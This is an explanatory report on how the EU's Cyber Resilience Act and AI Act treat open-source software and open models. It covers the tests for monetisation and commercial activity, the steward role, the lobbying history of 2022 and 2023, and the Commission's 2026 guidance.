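# Open-source exemptions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, and the rules for open models with systemic risk

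## Why does open source need special treatment in European product law?

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the AI Act are 2024 European Union laws on software and artificial intelligence. The CRA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, imposes cybersecurity requirements on "products with digital elements", which include baby monitors, smart locks, mobile apps and the software components inside them. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems as well as general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems.

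Both laws partly exempt open source, meaning software or models published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. The CRA still applies to open-source software that its maker monetises. Under recital 104 of the AI Act, being open source is not enough to exempt a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

### How product law assigns duties

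EU product law developed around physical goods. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) explains the concepts that EU product laws share. According to *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) by ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, the guide mainly covers machinery, toys, gas appliances, medical equipment, drones and other goods with the CE marking, the label a maker uses to declare that a product meets EU rules. The guide is not binding, but ICAEW considers it key to interpreting the law.

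Duties under EU product law begin when a product is "placed on the market", which means made available in the EU for the first time. A product is "made available" when it is supplied for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. The manufacturer is responsible for the product. Article 3(13) of the CRA defines the manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The AI Act works the same way, with a "provider" in place of the manufacturer.

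The CRA places heavy duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer must design the product to the law's security requirements and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Since 11 September 2026 it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of global revenue, as GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* noted while the law was still in draft.

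Free supply counts because price is a poor sign of whether a supplier is in business. Many companies give an app away to sell advertising or some other service. The law therefore relies on the phrase "commercial activity" to separate a business from a hobby, but the CRA's list of definitions does not include it. In a 2025 thread on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list, *A more positive take on CRA FAQs and flowcharts*, Dick Brooks wrote that he had looked for a definition in Article 3 and found only "placing on the market", and asked whether the two terms meant the same thing. Another participant pointed him to section 2.2 of the Blue Guide.

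There the Commission describes commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context". The same test applies to software and physical goods, and EDANA (2026), a trade association for makers of nonwoven fabrics, repeats the passage in guidelines on product safety. Non-profit organisations can also be engaged in commercial activity. Authorities decide case by case, considering factors such as how regularly the supplies are made, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should in principle not count as commercial.

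For software, the CRA's legislators added a list of their own in recital 15. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves.) Signs of commercial activity under the CRA include:

- charging a price for the product;
- charging for technical support, beyond recovering actual costs;
- intending to monetise, for instance through a software platform that carries the manufacturer's other paid services;
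- requiring users to hand over personal data, except for a few technical purposes;
- accepting donations that exceed the costs of designing, developing and providing the product.

Donations that a developer accepts without intending to make a profit do not count.

### A volunteer's library inside a paid product

Suppose a volunteer writes a small library that decodes video and publishes it in a public code repository. A company builds the library into the software of the baby monitors it sells. A year later, a researcher finds a flaw in the library that lets strangers watch the video feed.

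Product law assumes a manufacturer like the company. It sold the monitor, so it has revenue to pay for testing. It also knows what the device is for and can send out an update. The volunteer has no customer and no income from the library, and may not know that the monitor exists. The volunteer's only dealing with the company was through the standard text of the licence. The volunteer also cannot recall the library, because the licence lets every recipient keep, alter and pass on their copies.

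The volunteer's library is still software supplied for use in the EU, and being free does not by itself exempt it from product law. The Blue Guide's factors do not clearly exempt it either, since a library with a new release every month is hardly an "occasional" supply. The CRA's legislators addressed this in recital 18, under which regular releases do not in themselves make a supply commercial. More broadly, under the same recital, providing open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity. Supplying a component meant for other manufacturers' products counts as making it available on the market only if the original manufacturer monetises the component.

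The burden then stays with the maker of the monitor. Under recital 34 of the CRA, a manufacturer should exercise due diligence over the components it uses, including open-source components that nobody has placed on the market. It might check whether a component receives regular security updates, look it up in public vulnerability databases, or run extra tests. Its duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product, including every component. If it finds a flaw in the volunteer's library, it should tell the volunteer, fix the flaw and, where applicable, share the fix.

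This arrangement matters well beyond baby monitors. GitHub said that 96 percent of digital products contain open source, and that maintainers of popular projects are often overwhelmed to the point of burnout. GitHub had an interest in the outcome, because it hosts open-source projects and was campaigning for changes to the CRA when it published those claims. Still, a volunteer who faced a manufacturer's duties and fines, with no revenue to cover them, would have an incentive to take the library down, since that would be the easiest way to comply.

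One argument against special treatment is that a flaw in a popular library reaches every product that contains it, and fixing it once at the source takes less work than fixing it in each product. The legislators accepted part of this argument and created lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use.

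Some in industry wanted a broader exemption. DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a position paper from a technology trade association, starts from the premise that software differs from tangible goods because its supplier must also transfer usage rights and provide access. It concludes that agreeing to a licence without payment should not count as placing software on the market. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that expressly includes free supply. It would also let a company release its program under an open licence and earn money from related services without any duties under the CRA. A test based on monetisation applies those duties to the company but not to volunteers.

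### What an open licence grants, and what model weights leave out

An open-source licence is the copyright holder's standing permission for other people to copy and change the code, which copyright law would otherwise prevent. Under the CRA's definition, developers share the source code openly, and the licence gives all the rights that make the software "freely accessible, usable, modifiable and redistributable". Recital 102 of the AI Act allows such a licence to require that users credit the original provider and redistribute the work only under identical or comparable terms. Most open-source licences also disclaim any warranty, which leaves the user with nobody to claim against.

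AI models fit this scheme less neatly. A competent programmer who has a program's source code can read it, work out how the program functions and build it again. A model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that a computer adjusts as it processes training data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and alter it by further training, without asking the developer. They cannot tell from the weights what data the developer used, and they cannot train the same model from scratch without that data and the training code. Some developers also attach licences that restrict what users may do, so a model can be open-weight without being open source.

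Under recital 102 of the AI Act, an openly licensed general-purpose model counts as highly transparent if its developer publishes the parameters (including the weights), information on the architecture and information on usage. Training data is not on that list. But as with the volunteer's library, the developer cannot recall the weights once copies are in circulation.

### How the EU makes a law

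The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, then each settle a position. Parliament does much of its work in committees, and if nobody objects, a committee's text can become Parliament's position without a full vote, as GitHub warned developers before a committee vote on the CRA. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet in private, in a trilogue, to agree on a compromise that Parliament and the Council must both approve. The 2019 Copyright Directive illustrates the pace. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019) reports that five parliamentary committees took part in the discussions and that the lead committee voted on 20 June 2018. According to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright and related rights*, the full Parliament approved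 a revised position that September, negotiations opened in October, and the negotiators reached an informal agreement on 13 February 2019, which Parliament endorsed on 26 March and the Council on 15 April. A regulation, such as the CRA or the AI Act, then applies directly across the EU, while each member state must write a directive into national law. The Commission may also publish guidance, which helps companies interpret the law but cannot change it. In *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026), the Commission described its CRA guidance, which includes 67 worked examples, as non-binding.

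### The two exemptions of 2019

Two EU directives, adopted within weeks of each other, protected open source before the CRA or the AI Act existed.

The Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), made large content-sharing platforms liable for the copyright works their users upload. Source code is also a copyright work, and code-hosting sites hold enormous quantities of it from millions of users, so the new liability could easily have applied to them. Article 2(6) prevents this by excluding "open source software-developing and-sharing platforms" from the definition of "online content-sharing service providers". As the law firm Eubelius noted in *EU copyright*, the liability rule in Article 17 therefore does not apply to them. Article 2(6) also excludes online encyclopaedias and scientific repositories, but only not-for-profit ones. Software platforms face no such restriction, so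 a commercial host qualifies. Similarly, under recital 20 of the CRA, merely hosting products on open repositories does not count as making them available on the market.

The European Union's Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), gives consumers rights against traders who supply apps, files or online services. A consumer whose program does not work as it should can demand a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract, and the trader must provide updates, including security updates, for as long as the consumer may reasonably expect them. These rights arise when the consumer pays or provides personal data instead. The second condition was the danger for free software, because even a program that only sends crash reports to its developer may collect personal data.

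Article 3(5)(f) exempts software under a free and open-source licence from the directive if the consumer pays no price and the trader processes the consumer's personal data exclusively for "improving the security, compatibility or interoperability of that specific software". The legislators explained in recital 32 that openly shared software "can contribute to research and innovation in the market" and that they wanted to avoid obstructing it.

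Later laws reuse both phrases. Recital 17 of the CRA repeats the phrase about research and innovation. Recital 15 uses the data condition to describe commercial activity, which may include requiring users to let the supplier process their personal data for any purpose beyond "improving the security, compatibility or interoperability" of the software. In the AI Act, recital 103 closely follows the 2019 wording and excludes components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" from the exemption.

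The two later laws broadened the test. In 2019 it covered what a consumer gave a trader under a contract, whether money or data. It now covers any way the supplier earns from the software, so charging for support or for a platform around a free program can bring the program back under the law. The broader test is harder for developers to apply to their own projects, because they need to check their accounts to tell whether support fees exceed "actual costs", whereas it is easy to see whether a download has a price.

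### Timeline to December 2026

Neither law applies in full yet. The CRA will do so from 11 December 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/2847* (2024). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to move its main rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Two law firms' briefings, Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), give the dates of the draft and final CRA guidance.

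| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 15 September 2022 | The Commission proposes the CRA |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 December 2024 | The CRA enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first prohibitions apply |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI models, alongside a voluntary Code of Practice |
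| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 3 March 2026 | The Commission publishes draft guidance on the CRA |
| 11 June 2026 | The first CRA provisions apply |
| 24 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its final CRA guidance |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
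| 11 September 2026 | The CRA's reporting duties apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies |

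## How did open-source groups change the Cyber Resilience Act?

The Commission's proposal of September 2022 dealt with open source in a single recital. Lasota's *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments* counts 57 uses of the term in the final CRA, across ten recitals and 13 articles. In the 14 months between the proposal and the political deal, foundations, companies and individual developers argued that the draft would treat people who give software away as manufacturers. They got most of what they wanted, but only a partial concession on paid support. The law's new category for foundations, the open-source software steward, seems to have come from the negotiators.

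### Recital 10 and paid support

Under recital 10 of the proposal, the law would not cover open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The Commission listed four signs of commercial activity: charging for the product, charging for technical support, providing a platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services, and using personal data for anything beyond a few technical purposes. It gave no rule for donations, contributors who write code as part of their jobs, foundations or code repositories.

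Some of the first objections concerned paid support. The Internet Society's *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022) cited at least two non-profits that distribute, and offer support for, open-source DNS software, which translates domain names into network addresses. A month later, in *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, Aertsen described how the proposal would affect one such organisation, Aertsen's employer, the Dutch foundation NLnet Labs.

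NLnet Labs gives its programs away and pays its developers from donations and support contracts. Under recital 10 of the proposal, those contracts would have made it a manufacturer. Almost all of its software also looked likely to fall on the proposal's list of "critical" products, many of which would need an outside audit. Rybczyńska (2023), in *The European Cyber Resilience Act*, put the typical budget for a security assessment at tens of thousands of dollars or euros. Few users would have helped pay for one, since fewer than ten paid towards development across an estimated 2,000 installations of one NLnet Labs program and 1,400 networks running another.

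The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts more than 400 open-source projects, described the Act's likely effects on its own work in *European Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). In a second post, it warned that requiring the CE mark for free software could alter the "social contract" of open source, in which developers charge nothing and their licences disclaim liability.

### The requests of January 2023

In January 2023 several groups sent the Commission formal comments. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels organisation that promotes open technology, welcomed the intention behind recital 10 but listed three problems with the recital. Eclipse, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and three business associations supported the submission. The OSI, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, also wrote separately, in *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it’s dangerous*. It wanted the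 law to exclude all activity before the commercial deployment of software, and to make only those who profit directly from that deployment responsible for a CE mark.

GitHub went further and drafted replacement text. GitHub's *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023) asked legislators to:

- replace "commercial activity" with "paid or monetised product";
- leave technical support, consulting and sponsorship out of scope altogether;
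- move the exemption from a recital into Article 2, which defines the law's scope;
- make clear that code-hosting platforms and package managers (services that deliver software components to developers) are not "distributors" with duties of their own;
- separate components from finished products, so that libgit2, a version-control component, would not face the same requirements as a program sold to businesses.

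GitHub argued that open-source projects often fix flaws promptly, but the companies that ship products install the fixes too late. Its example was the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed data on nearly 150 million people after the company failed to apply an available patch. If that is the usual pattern, pressuring the volunteers who write the patches achieves little.

The officials who wrote the law met their critics in person the following month at FOSDEM, an annual gathering of open-source developers in Brussels. The session ran for almost two hours, according to FOSDEM's programme entry, *How regulating software for the European market could impact FOSS*. Benjamin Bögel of the Commission introduced the CRA, a colleague introduced the new Product Liability Directive, and Aertsen presented the view of a small non-profit. In *The European regulators listened to the Open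 Source communities!*, the OSI called it a "first-of-a-kind main track appearance" by the people who write such laws.

Many of the questions were about what "commercial activity" meant. According to Rybczyńska, the answer was that even charities would have to expect a case-by-case decision. A Commission representative also said the aim was to make manufacturers check the components they use. That was close to what the developers wanted, but recital 10 did not guarantee it.

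### The open letter and the MEPs' amendments

Nicola Danti, the Italian liberal who steered the bill through Parliament's industry committee as rapporteur, published a first set of amendments on 31 March. His *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Danti, 2023) kept all four signs of commercial activity, including paid support, and added that manufacturers must take responsibility for non-commercial open source they build into their products. The draft did not address the developers' main complaint.

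On 17 April a dozen organisations published the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They included the OSI, OpenForum Europe, Linux Foundation Europe, the Document Foundation and Software Heritage, but not the Python or Apache foundations. The signatories wrote that the EU was about to regulate more than 70 percent of the software in Europe "without an in-depth consultation", and warned of a chilling effect on development.

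They made four general requests: recognise what is different about open source, consult its community, allow for its varied development practices, and set up a permanent channel for dialogue. The letter contains no draft wording, so it cannot be the source of any particular clause, but it may have helped put the subject on the agenda. Eight days later the industry committee debated Danti's report, including who should be responsible for free software, according to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, ‘Danti’ report seeks to avoid placing too much responsibility*.

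MEPs then made specific proposals. In the internal market committee, Karen Melchior and two colleagues tabled six amendments on 26 April. Melchior (2023), in *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, proposed that public code repositories "operate as a public good" and should have no duties under the law. Manufacturers would answer for the open-source components they use unless someone had agreed to provide commercial support. Melchior also wanted to exempt freeware, which is proprietary software offered free of charge. In the industry committee, Groothuis, in *48 Amendments of Bart Groothuis related to 2022/0272(COD)*, proposed limiting commercial activity to charging for the use of a product with the aim of making a profit "beyond mere technical support". On 31 May, the European Parliament (2023) published its reply to citizens who had written to its President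 about open source.

### Two positions in July 2023

The industry committee adopted Parliament's position on 19 July by 61 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions, according to the developer news site DevClass. Under the adopted text, paid support now counted as commercial only if its price exceeded actual costs. Individual contributors had no duties, and hosting open-source software on an open repository did not count as putting it on the market (Danti, 2023, *Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*).

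But the committee had also tried to define a commercial project by who developed it. A "fully decentralised" project, in which no single company controlled what entered the code, would probably be non-commercial. A project whose main contributors were company employees who could accept or reject changes would generally be commercial. Donations would not make a project commercial unless they were recurring and came from companies.

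A free encryption library might have three maintainers, two of whom work for a carmaker that uses it. Even if the library earned nothing, Parliament's text would generally treat it as a commercial product because the carmaker's staff approve its changes. If the carmaker withdrew them, the library would fall outside the law but lose two of the people who fix its flaws. GitHub raised this objection shortly before the vote and predicted that projects would ban corporate maintainers and that companies would forbid their staff to contribute. It also objected that regular company donations could bring a project under the law.

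In early July, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software users' rights, had reported in *Interoperable Europe +++ Cyber Resilience Act +++ AI Act* (2023) that a first committee backed its demand for protection. On the day of the vote, FSFE's *Cyber Resilience Act & Free Software* (2023) judged Parliament's position better than the Commission's but "watered down". DevClass reported that the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used server programs, called the bill an "impending tragedy". A week later, the teams behind several free website-building systems sent TYPO3's *Open Letter on the Significance of Free and Open Source Software* (2023), which said their software powered more than half of all European websites.

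The member states reached their position on the same day as Parliament's committee. Their text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaced the Commission's recital 10 and qualified the rule on paid support. GitHub thought it better reflected how people build and maintain open source. Rybczyńska read it as exempting more products than Parliament's version.

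### The deal, and where the steward came from

Shortly before the three institutions began to negotiate, European open-source groups sent another open letter. According to the Eclipse Foundation's (2023) summary, the letter warned that small firms would have fewer open-source projects to draw on and that large corporations would gain more control over open-source initiatives.

The steward appeared in drafts that circulated during the autumn. The developer Bert Hubert described an early version in *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*. A steward would be an organisation that made open-source products available on the market, worked to keep them viable, and either ran their infrastructure or governed them. The software also had to result from "collaborative development", which the draft defined as development that no single person controls. Hubert could not see how an organisation would govern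 software that nobody controlled. One of his own programs would not qualify as collaborative because he wrote it alone, but it would if he gave a friend the right to change the code.

Under the draft, a steward would have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", document its security tests, and report incidents to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours, but it would not face fines. Hubert wanted to drop direct regulation of foundations and have manufacturers pay instead. Under this proposal, manufacturers could meet their duty to check components through industry coalitions that audited and improved shared code.

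The negotiators kept the steward but made its role lighter. The text they agreed on 30 November, Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), places the steward under a "light-touch and tailor-made regulatory regime". According to the recital, this is because many open-source products matter for cybersecurity even though nobody has placed them on the market.

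Neither GitHub's submission nor the April letter had proposed such a role, and Parliament's July recitals do not mention it. The OSI's recommendation would have left most foundations with no duties. The most likely explanation is that the negotiators were willing to spare foundations the duties of a manufacturer, but not to leave widely used components with nobody responsible for them. The Eclipse Foundation later welcomed the category as recognition of the part foundations play.

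The final law keeps the substance of the November text but renumbers the recitals. The table compares it with the Commission's proposal and Parliament's position.

| Issue | Commission, September 2022 | Parliament, July 2023 | Deal of November 2023 and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid support | A sign of commercial activity | A sign of commercial activity only if the price does more than recover actual costs | Same as Parliament |
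| Donations | No rule | Not commercial without a profit motive, unless they are recurring and come from companies | Not commercial without a profit motive; donations above the product's costs can be a sign of commercial activity |
| Employed contributors | No rule | Project generally commercial if company employees are its main contributors and control changes | Contributions or funding from manufacturers do not in themselves make a project commercial |
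| Foundations | No rule | No separate rule | Non-profits' development is not commercial if all earnings after costs serve non-profit aims; some foundations become stewards |
| Repositories | No rule | Hosting is not making available; most platforms are not distributors | Hosting is not making available |

The deal also included a more general rule that whether a product's supply is commercial depends on whether the manufacturer monetises it, regardless of the circumstances in which it was developed or how its developers financed it. OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023) called this a "crucial clarification". In the encryption library example, the carmaker's employees can stay on the project without making the library's supply commercial.

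### The case for keeping commercial open source in scope

Danti gave the same explanation in March and July: developers who receive no financial return should not have to comply, but open source supplied commercially must be covered "to ensure the cybersecurity of the Union's ecosystem". A flaw in a firewall is equally dangerous to the business that buys it whether the code is public or secret. If an open-source licence were enough for an exemption, the seller of an open firewall would avoid costs that its proprietary competitor had to pay.

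The OSI agreed with much of this. In *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, it wrote that excluding software simply because it was open source would open "a significant loophole for openwashing", meaning false or empty claims of openness. An open licence alone would have been enough to escape the law. The OSI wanted open-source and proprietary software to be treated equally during development. Companies develop proprietary software in private, and the law doesn't apply until they release a product. Open-source developers publish unfinished versions as they work, so a law triggered by publication would apply to them much earlier.

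The OSI also warned that any test of what counts as commercial would fit some business models and harm others, because people make money from open source in so many ways. The legislators used such a test anyway. They probably had little choice if they wanted to cover companies but exempt volunteers, and the OSI's own proposal, which was based on "commercial deployment", needed a similar distinction.

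Consumer and digital-rights groups had reasons to resist a wide exemption. Danti listed the European consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC among those who gave input. Lasota, who has also worked for the FSFE, writes that some civil-society and consumer groups backed regulation to strengthen cybersecurity as a public good, and that corporate demands for full exclusion from liability caused concern. The digital-rights network EDRi supported the law and wanted device makers to provide ten years of security updates. EDRi would have exempted open-source projects only if they were not-for-profit or came from micro-enterprises, so large software companies would have stayed in scope.

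Lasota cites Log4j, an open-source logging component whose 2021 flaw affected products across the industry, as evidence that the sector needed improvement. Lasota also notes that open-source groups accepted the need for a law. A developer who works on Linux-based products, commenting under Rybczyńska's article, expected the law to be "a mess" but saw one benefit: companies that merely package other people's open-source code would have to take some responsibility for its security. Another commenter thought the critics were looking for worst-case readings of the law.

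### How much did the campaign cause?

The best evidence that open-source groups influenced the text concerns repositories. The Commission's proposal had no rule for them, and neither did Danti's March draft. GitHub's January submission asked for protection for package managers and for "code hosting and collaboration platforms". Parliament's July recital uses that exact phrase, and GitHub is on Danti's list. Melchior's amendment sought the same result in different words. The change benefits volunteer-run repositories as well as GitHub's own platform.

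The rule that exempts unmonetised components also matches a GitHub request, but the wording is not GitHub's, and the Council had already reported in July that it had clarified the status of open-source components. The emphasis on monetisation also resembles GitHub's proposed phrase, "paid or monetised product". However, the Commission's first draft already mentioned platforms through which a manufacturer "monetises other services", so the negotiators need not have taken the word from GitHub.

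Some similarities between open-source groups' proposals and Parliament's text are only weak evidence of influence. GitHub's draft recital included an estimate that open source adds €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and the same figures appear in an industry committee amendment of 4 May, recorded by Parltrack (2023), and then in Parliament's position. All three texts credit the figures to Commission research, which any MEP's office could have found on its own.

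The deal matched what GitHub had asked for in July on donations and employed contributors. But GitHub was opposing rules that Parliament had added to the Commission's proposal, so the campaign helped remove a problem that had arisen during the debate about how to protect open source. The Council's text also gave negotiators an alternative they could adopt without any lobbying.

Open-source groups got part of what they wanted on paid support. The Internet Society and NLnet Labs had objected to the rule on it, and GitHub wanted support out of scope entirely. The legislators instead let suppliers recover their costs, which none of the three had proposed. A foundation that charges only enough for support to break even is not a manufacturer because of those charges, but a company that makes a profit on support may be one.

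The deal matches half of EDRi's request, since it protects non-profits but has no equivalent exemption for micro-enterprises. NLnet Labs' complaint about audits also had an effect. Manufacturers of open-source products on the stricter list may assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation (Aertsen, 2024, *What I learned in Brussels*). The Commission justified this at FOSDEM in 2024 by saying that anyone can inspect an open product, so a third party does not need to vouch for it.

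The OSI took credit for the outcome, declaring that its recommendation "has been accepted and implemented". That is true of the CE mark, which stewards may not affix, but less true of the request to exclude everything before commercial deployment, because a foundation that acts as a steward has duties whether or not it profits from anyone's product. The Python Software Foundation credited the final text with "a crisper understanding of how open source software works", and Apache called it much better than most had imagined possible at the end of the summer. Both expressed relief at the result, but neither said who had brought it about. Danti came closer to doing so in Parliament's statement on the deal, according to which MEPs had addressed the open-source community's concerns.

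Companies and member states were also pushing in this direction. Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Siemens, which all use open source in their products, are on Danti's list. Eclipse, the OSI and NLnet Labs are not on it, but the list was voluntary, and it does include OpenForum Europe, which had submitted comments backed by Eclipse and the OSI. By 26 October 2022, before NLnet Labs published its critique, member states had already found that the proposal's scope needed clarification. Recital 10 would therefore probably have been narrowed somewhat without a campaign, but its detailed protections for repositories and company-backed projects are harder to explain without one.

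Aertsen claimed less of the credit, writing in *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards* (2024) that engagement by many independent voices "helped to change the outcome". According to the earlier retrospective, the community noticed the proposal only after the Commission had published it, had to work much harder as a result, and "got lucky". The OSI said that developers and foundations could not sustain the effort they had made in 2023, and asked the Commission to find a better way to involve them in future laws.

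## Who answers for open-source software under the final Cyber Resilience Act?

Under the final CRA, the publisher of an open-source program is its manufacturer, its steward, or someone with no duties. The role is set separately for each program, so a company can be the manufacturer of one and the steward of another. It depends on whether the source code is openly shared under a free licence, who controls the releases, whether that party monetises the software, and whether it is an individual or a legal entity such as a company or foundation.

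In its guidance of 27 July 2026, the Commission explained how it applies these criteria. The March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (European Commission, 2026), included a flowchart and 21 worked examples on open source. The public consultation ran from 3 March to 13 April, according to the risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the industry group Cybersecurity Coalition (2026) expects the guidance to influence the national authorities that enforce the law.

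The table gives the outcome for a publisher who controls the releases of openly shared software.

| Publisher | Monetises the software? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | No | No duties |
| Individual | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Company | No | Steward, if it gives sustained support to software meant for commercial use; otherwise no duties |
| Company | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Non-profit that spends all earnings after costs on non-profit aims | Either | Steward, on the same conditions as a company; otherwise no duties |

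### Openly shared code

Article 3(48) requires both an open-source licence and openly shared source code. A company that uses an open-source licence but shares the code only with paying customers therefore cannot use the rules for open source.

Contract work often fails in the same way. Fermigier (2026), on the French open-source site LinuxFr.org, describes a contractor who writes a program for one client and delivers it under a free licence without publishing it. According to the Commission's FAQ, a contractor who supplies such a program under their own name is the manufacturer. The Eclipse Foundation's working group on the CRA considers installing or configuring an existing program for a client to be a service.

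The Commission relaxed this part of the test after the consultation, in which the Cybersecurity Coalition had complained that the draft defined open source too narrowly for the way developers share code. According to Orrick, code is openly shared under the final version if it is public either "upstream" (in the project that a program draws on) or "downstream" (in a version built from it). That should help companies whose code reaches the public through another organisation's repository.

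In the draft, the Commission also answered the Open Source Initiative's objection that a law triggered by publication would apply to open-source developers too early. It wrote that sharing unfinished code for testing or review does not place the code on the market.

### Control over releases

The CRA does not apply to people who contribute code to software that is not under their responsibility. The Commission assigns responsibility to whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Developers usually call these people maintainers. Permission to change the code, known as commit access, is not enough to make someone responsible.

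A carmaker whose employees write most of an encryption library therefore has no duties for the library itself if somebody else decides what goes into each release. A service company that installs an open-source program on a customer's server does not become the program's manufacturer.

However, under Article 22, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product and makes it available on the market becomes a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reports that under the final guidance, the modifying company's duties extend only to the part it changed if the change does not affect the security of the whole product.

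### What counts as monetising

Charging for software, or for some of its features, is the clearest way to monetise it. Selling other things through a free program also counts. The March draft gives the example of a free VPN (a program that routes internet traffic through another server) whose users can pay for additional servers. Another example is a free fitness tracker that people can use only if they let the publisher process their personal data for targeted advertising.

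Recital 15 counts support fees only above actual costs, but the Commission's guidance mostly spares publishers who sell support from having to check their accounts. Orrick reports that merely offering support, consultancy or training as a separate purchase does not put free software on the market. In the draft guidance, the Commission said the deciding factor was whether people must pay for access to the software itself. A publisher who sells an edition of an operating system with technical assistance included is a manufacturer, while one who gives away a command-line tool and sells training in how to use it is not.

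On this reading, NLnet Labs, the Dutch foundation that feared its support contracts would make it a manufacturer, would probably be a steward, as long as its customers were not paying for a special version of its programs. The guidance gives open-source groups much of what GitHub asked for in 2023 and failed to get into the law. It is also harder to reconcile with recital 15, under which the outcome depends on how much the support earns. A court that followed the recital closely could decide against a company with a profitable support business.

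The actual-cost test still matters for individuals who bundle support with the software. The draft counts a developer's reasonable living expenses among those costs, so an individual can earn a fair living from such support without becoming a manufacturer.

Under recital 15, both the amount of the donations and whether the developer intends to make a profit matter, but the Commission gives more weight to the intention. A donation link does not show an intention to profit, even when the donations exceed the costs. Donations count as a price when users have to give money to get something essential. In one example from the Commission's draft, software is on the market because its publisher leaves the source code public but provides ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes only to donors.

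Suppose a developer maintains a library for reading PDF files, publishes it under an open licence and links to a donation page. Three software companies use the library and donate every month. The developer has no duties under the CRA because the code is public, the developer decides what goes into each release, and nobody has to pay for anything. The developer would still have no duties if one of the companies paid for a new feature that was open to everyone, because under recital 18 it does not matter how developers finance their work. If the developer later reserved security updates for donors, the library would be on the market and the developer would be its manufacturer.

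Non-profits have more freedom in how they earn money from their software. If an organisation's rules ensure that all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims, the software it publishes is not on the market, whatever the source of the earnings. The draft's example is an open-source browser that earns revenue through partnerships with search engines. According to a footnote, the same holds for a non-profit that sells an edition with technical assistance. A non-profit and a company with shareholders could therefore have very different duties even if their browsers had the same code, users and search deals.

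### Free and paid editions from one company

Many open-source companies publish a free "community" edition and sell a paid edition with nearly the same code. Under the final guidance, such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who sells a paid edition has no duties for the free one. Greenbone's *Cyber Resilience Act and Open Source Software* describes how the company stewards the OPENVAS project and accepts a manufacturer's full duties for the commercial products built on it.

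A company that offers a backup program in paid and free editions must assess the security risks of the paid edition, complete the conformity procedure, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. None of these duties apply to the free edition. Its users will usually benefit anyway, because fixes are easy to carry over between editions, but they have no guaranteed support period.

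Fermigier doubts that the law allows this double role. The English version of Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which Fermigier reads as barring a company that manufactures any product from being a steward. The French version has *autre que le fabricant*, "other than the manufacturer", which would let a company be the steward of one product and the manufacturer of another, but not both for the same product. All 24 language versions have equal legal force. Fermigier concludes that the Commission has granted, in a document it can revise, a permission that no version of the law contains.

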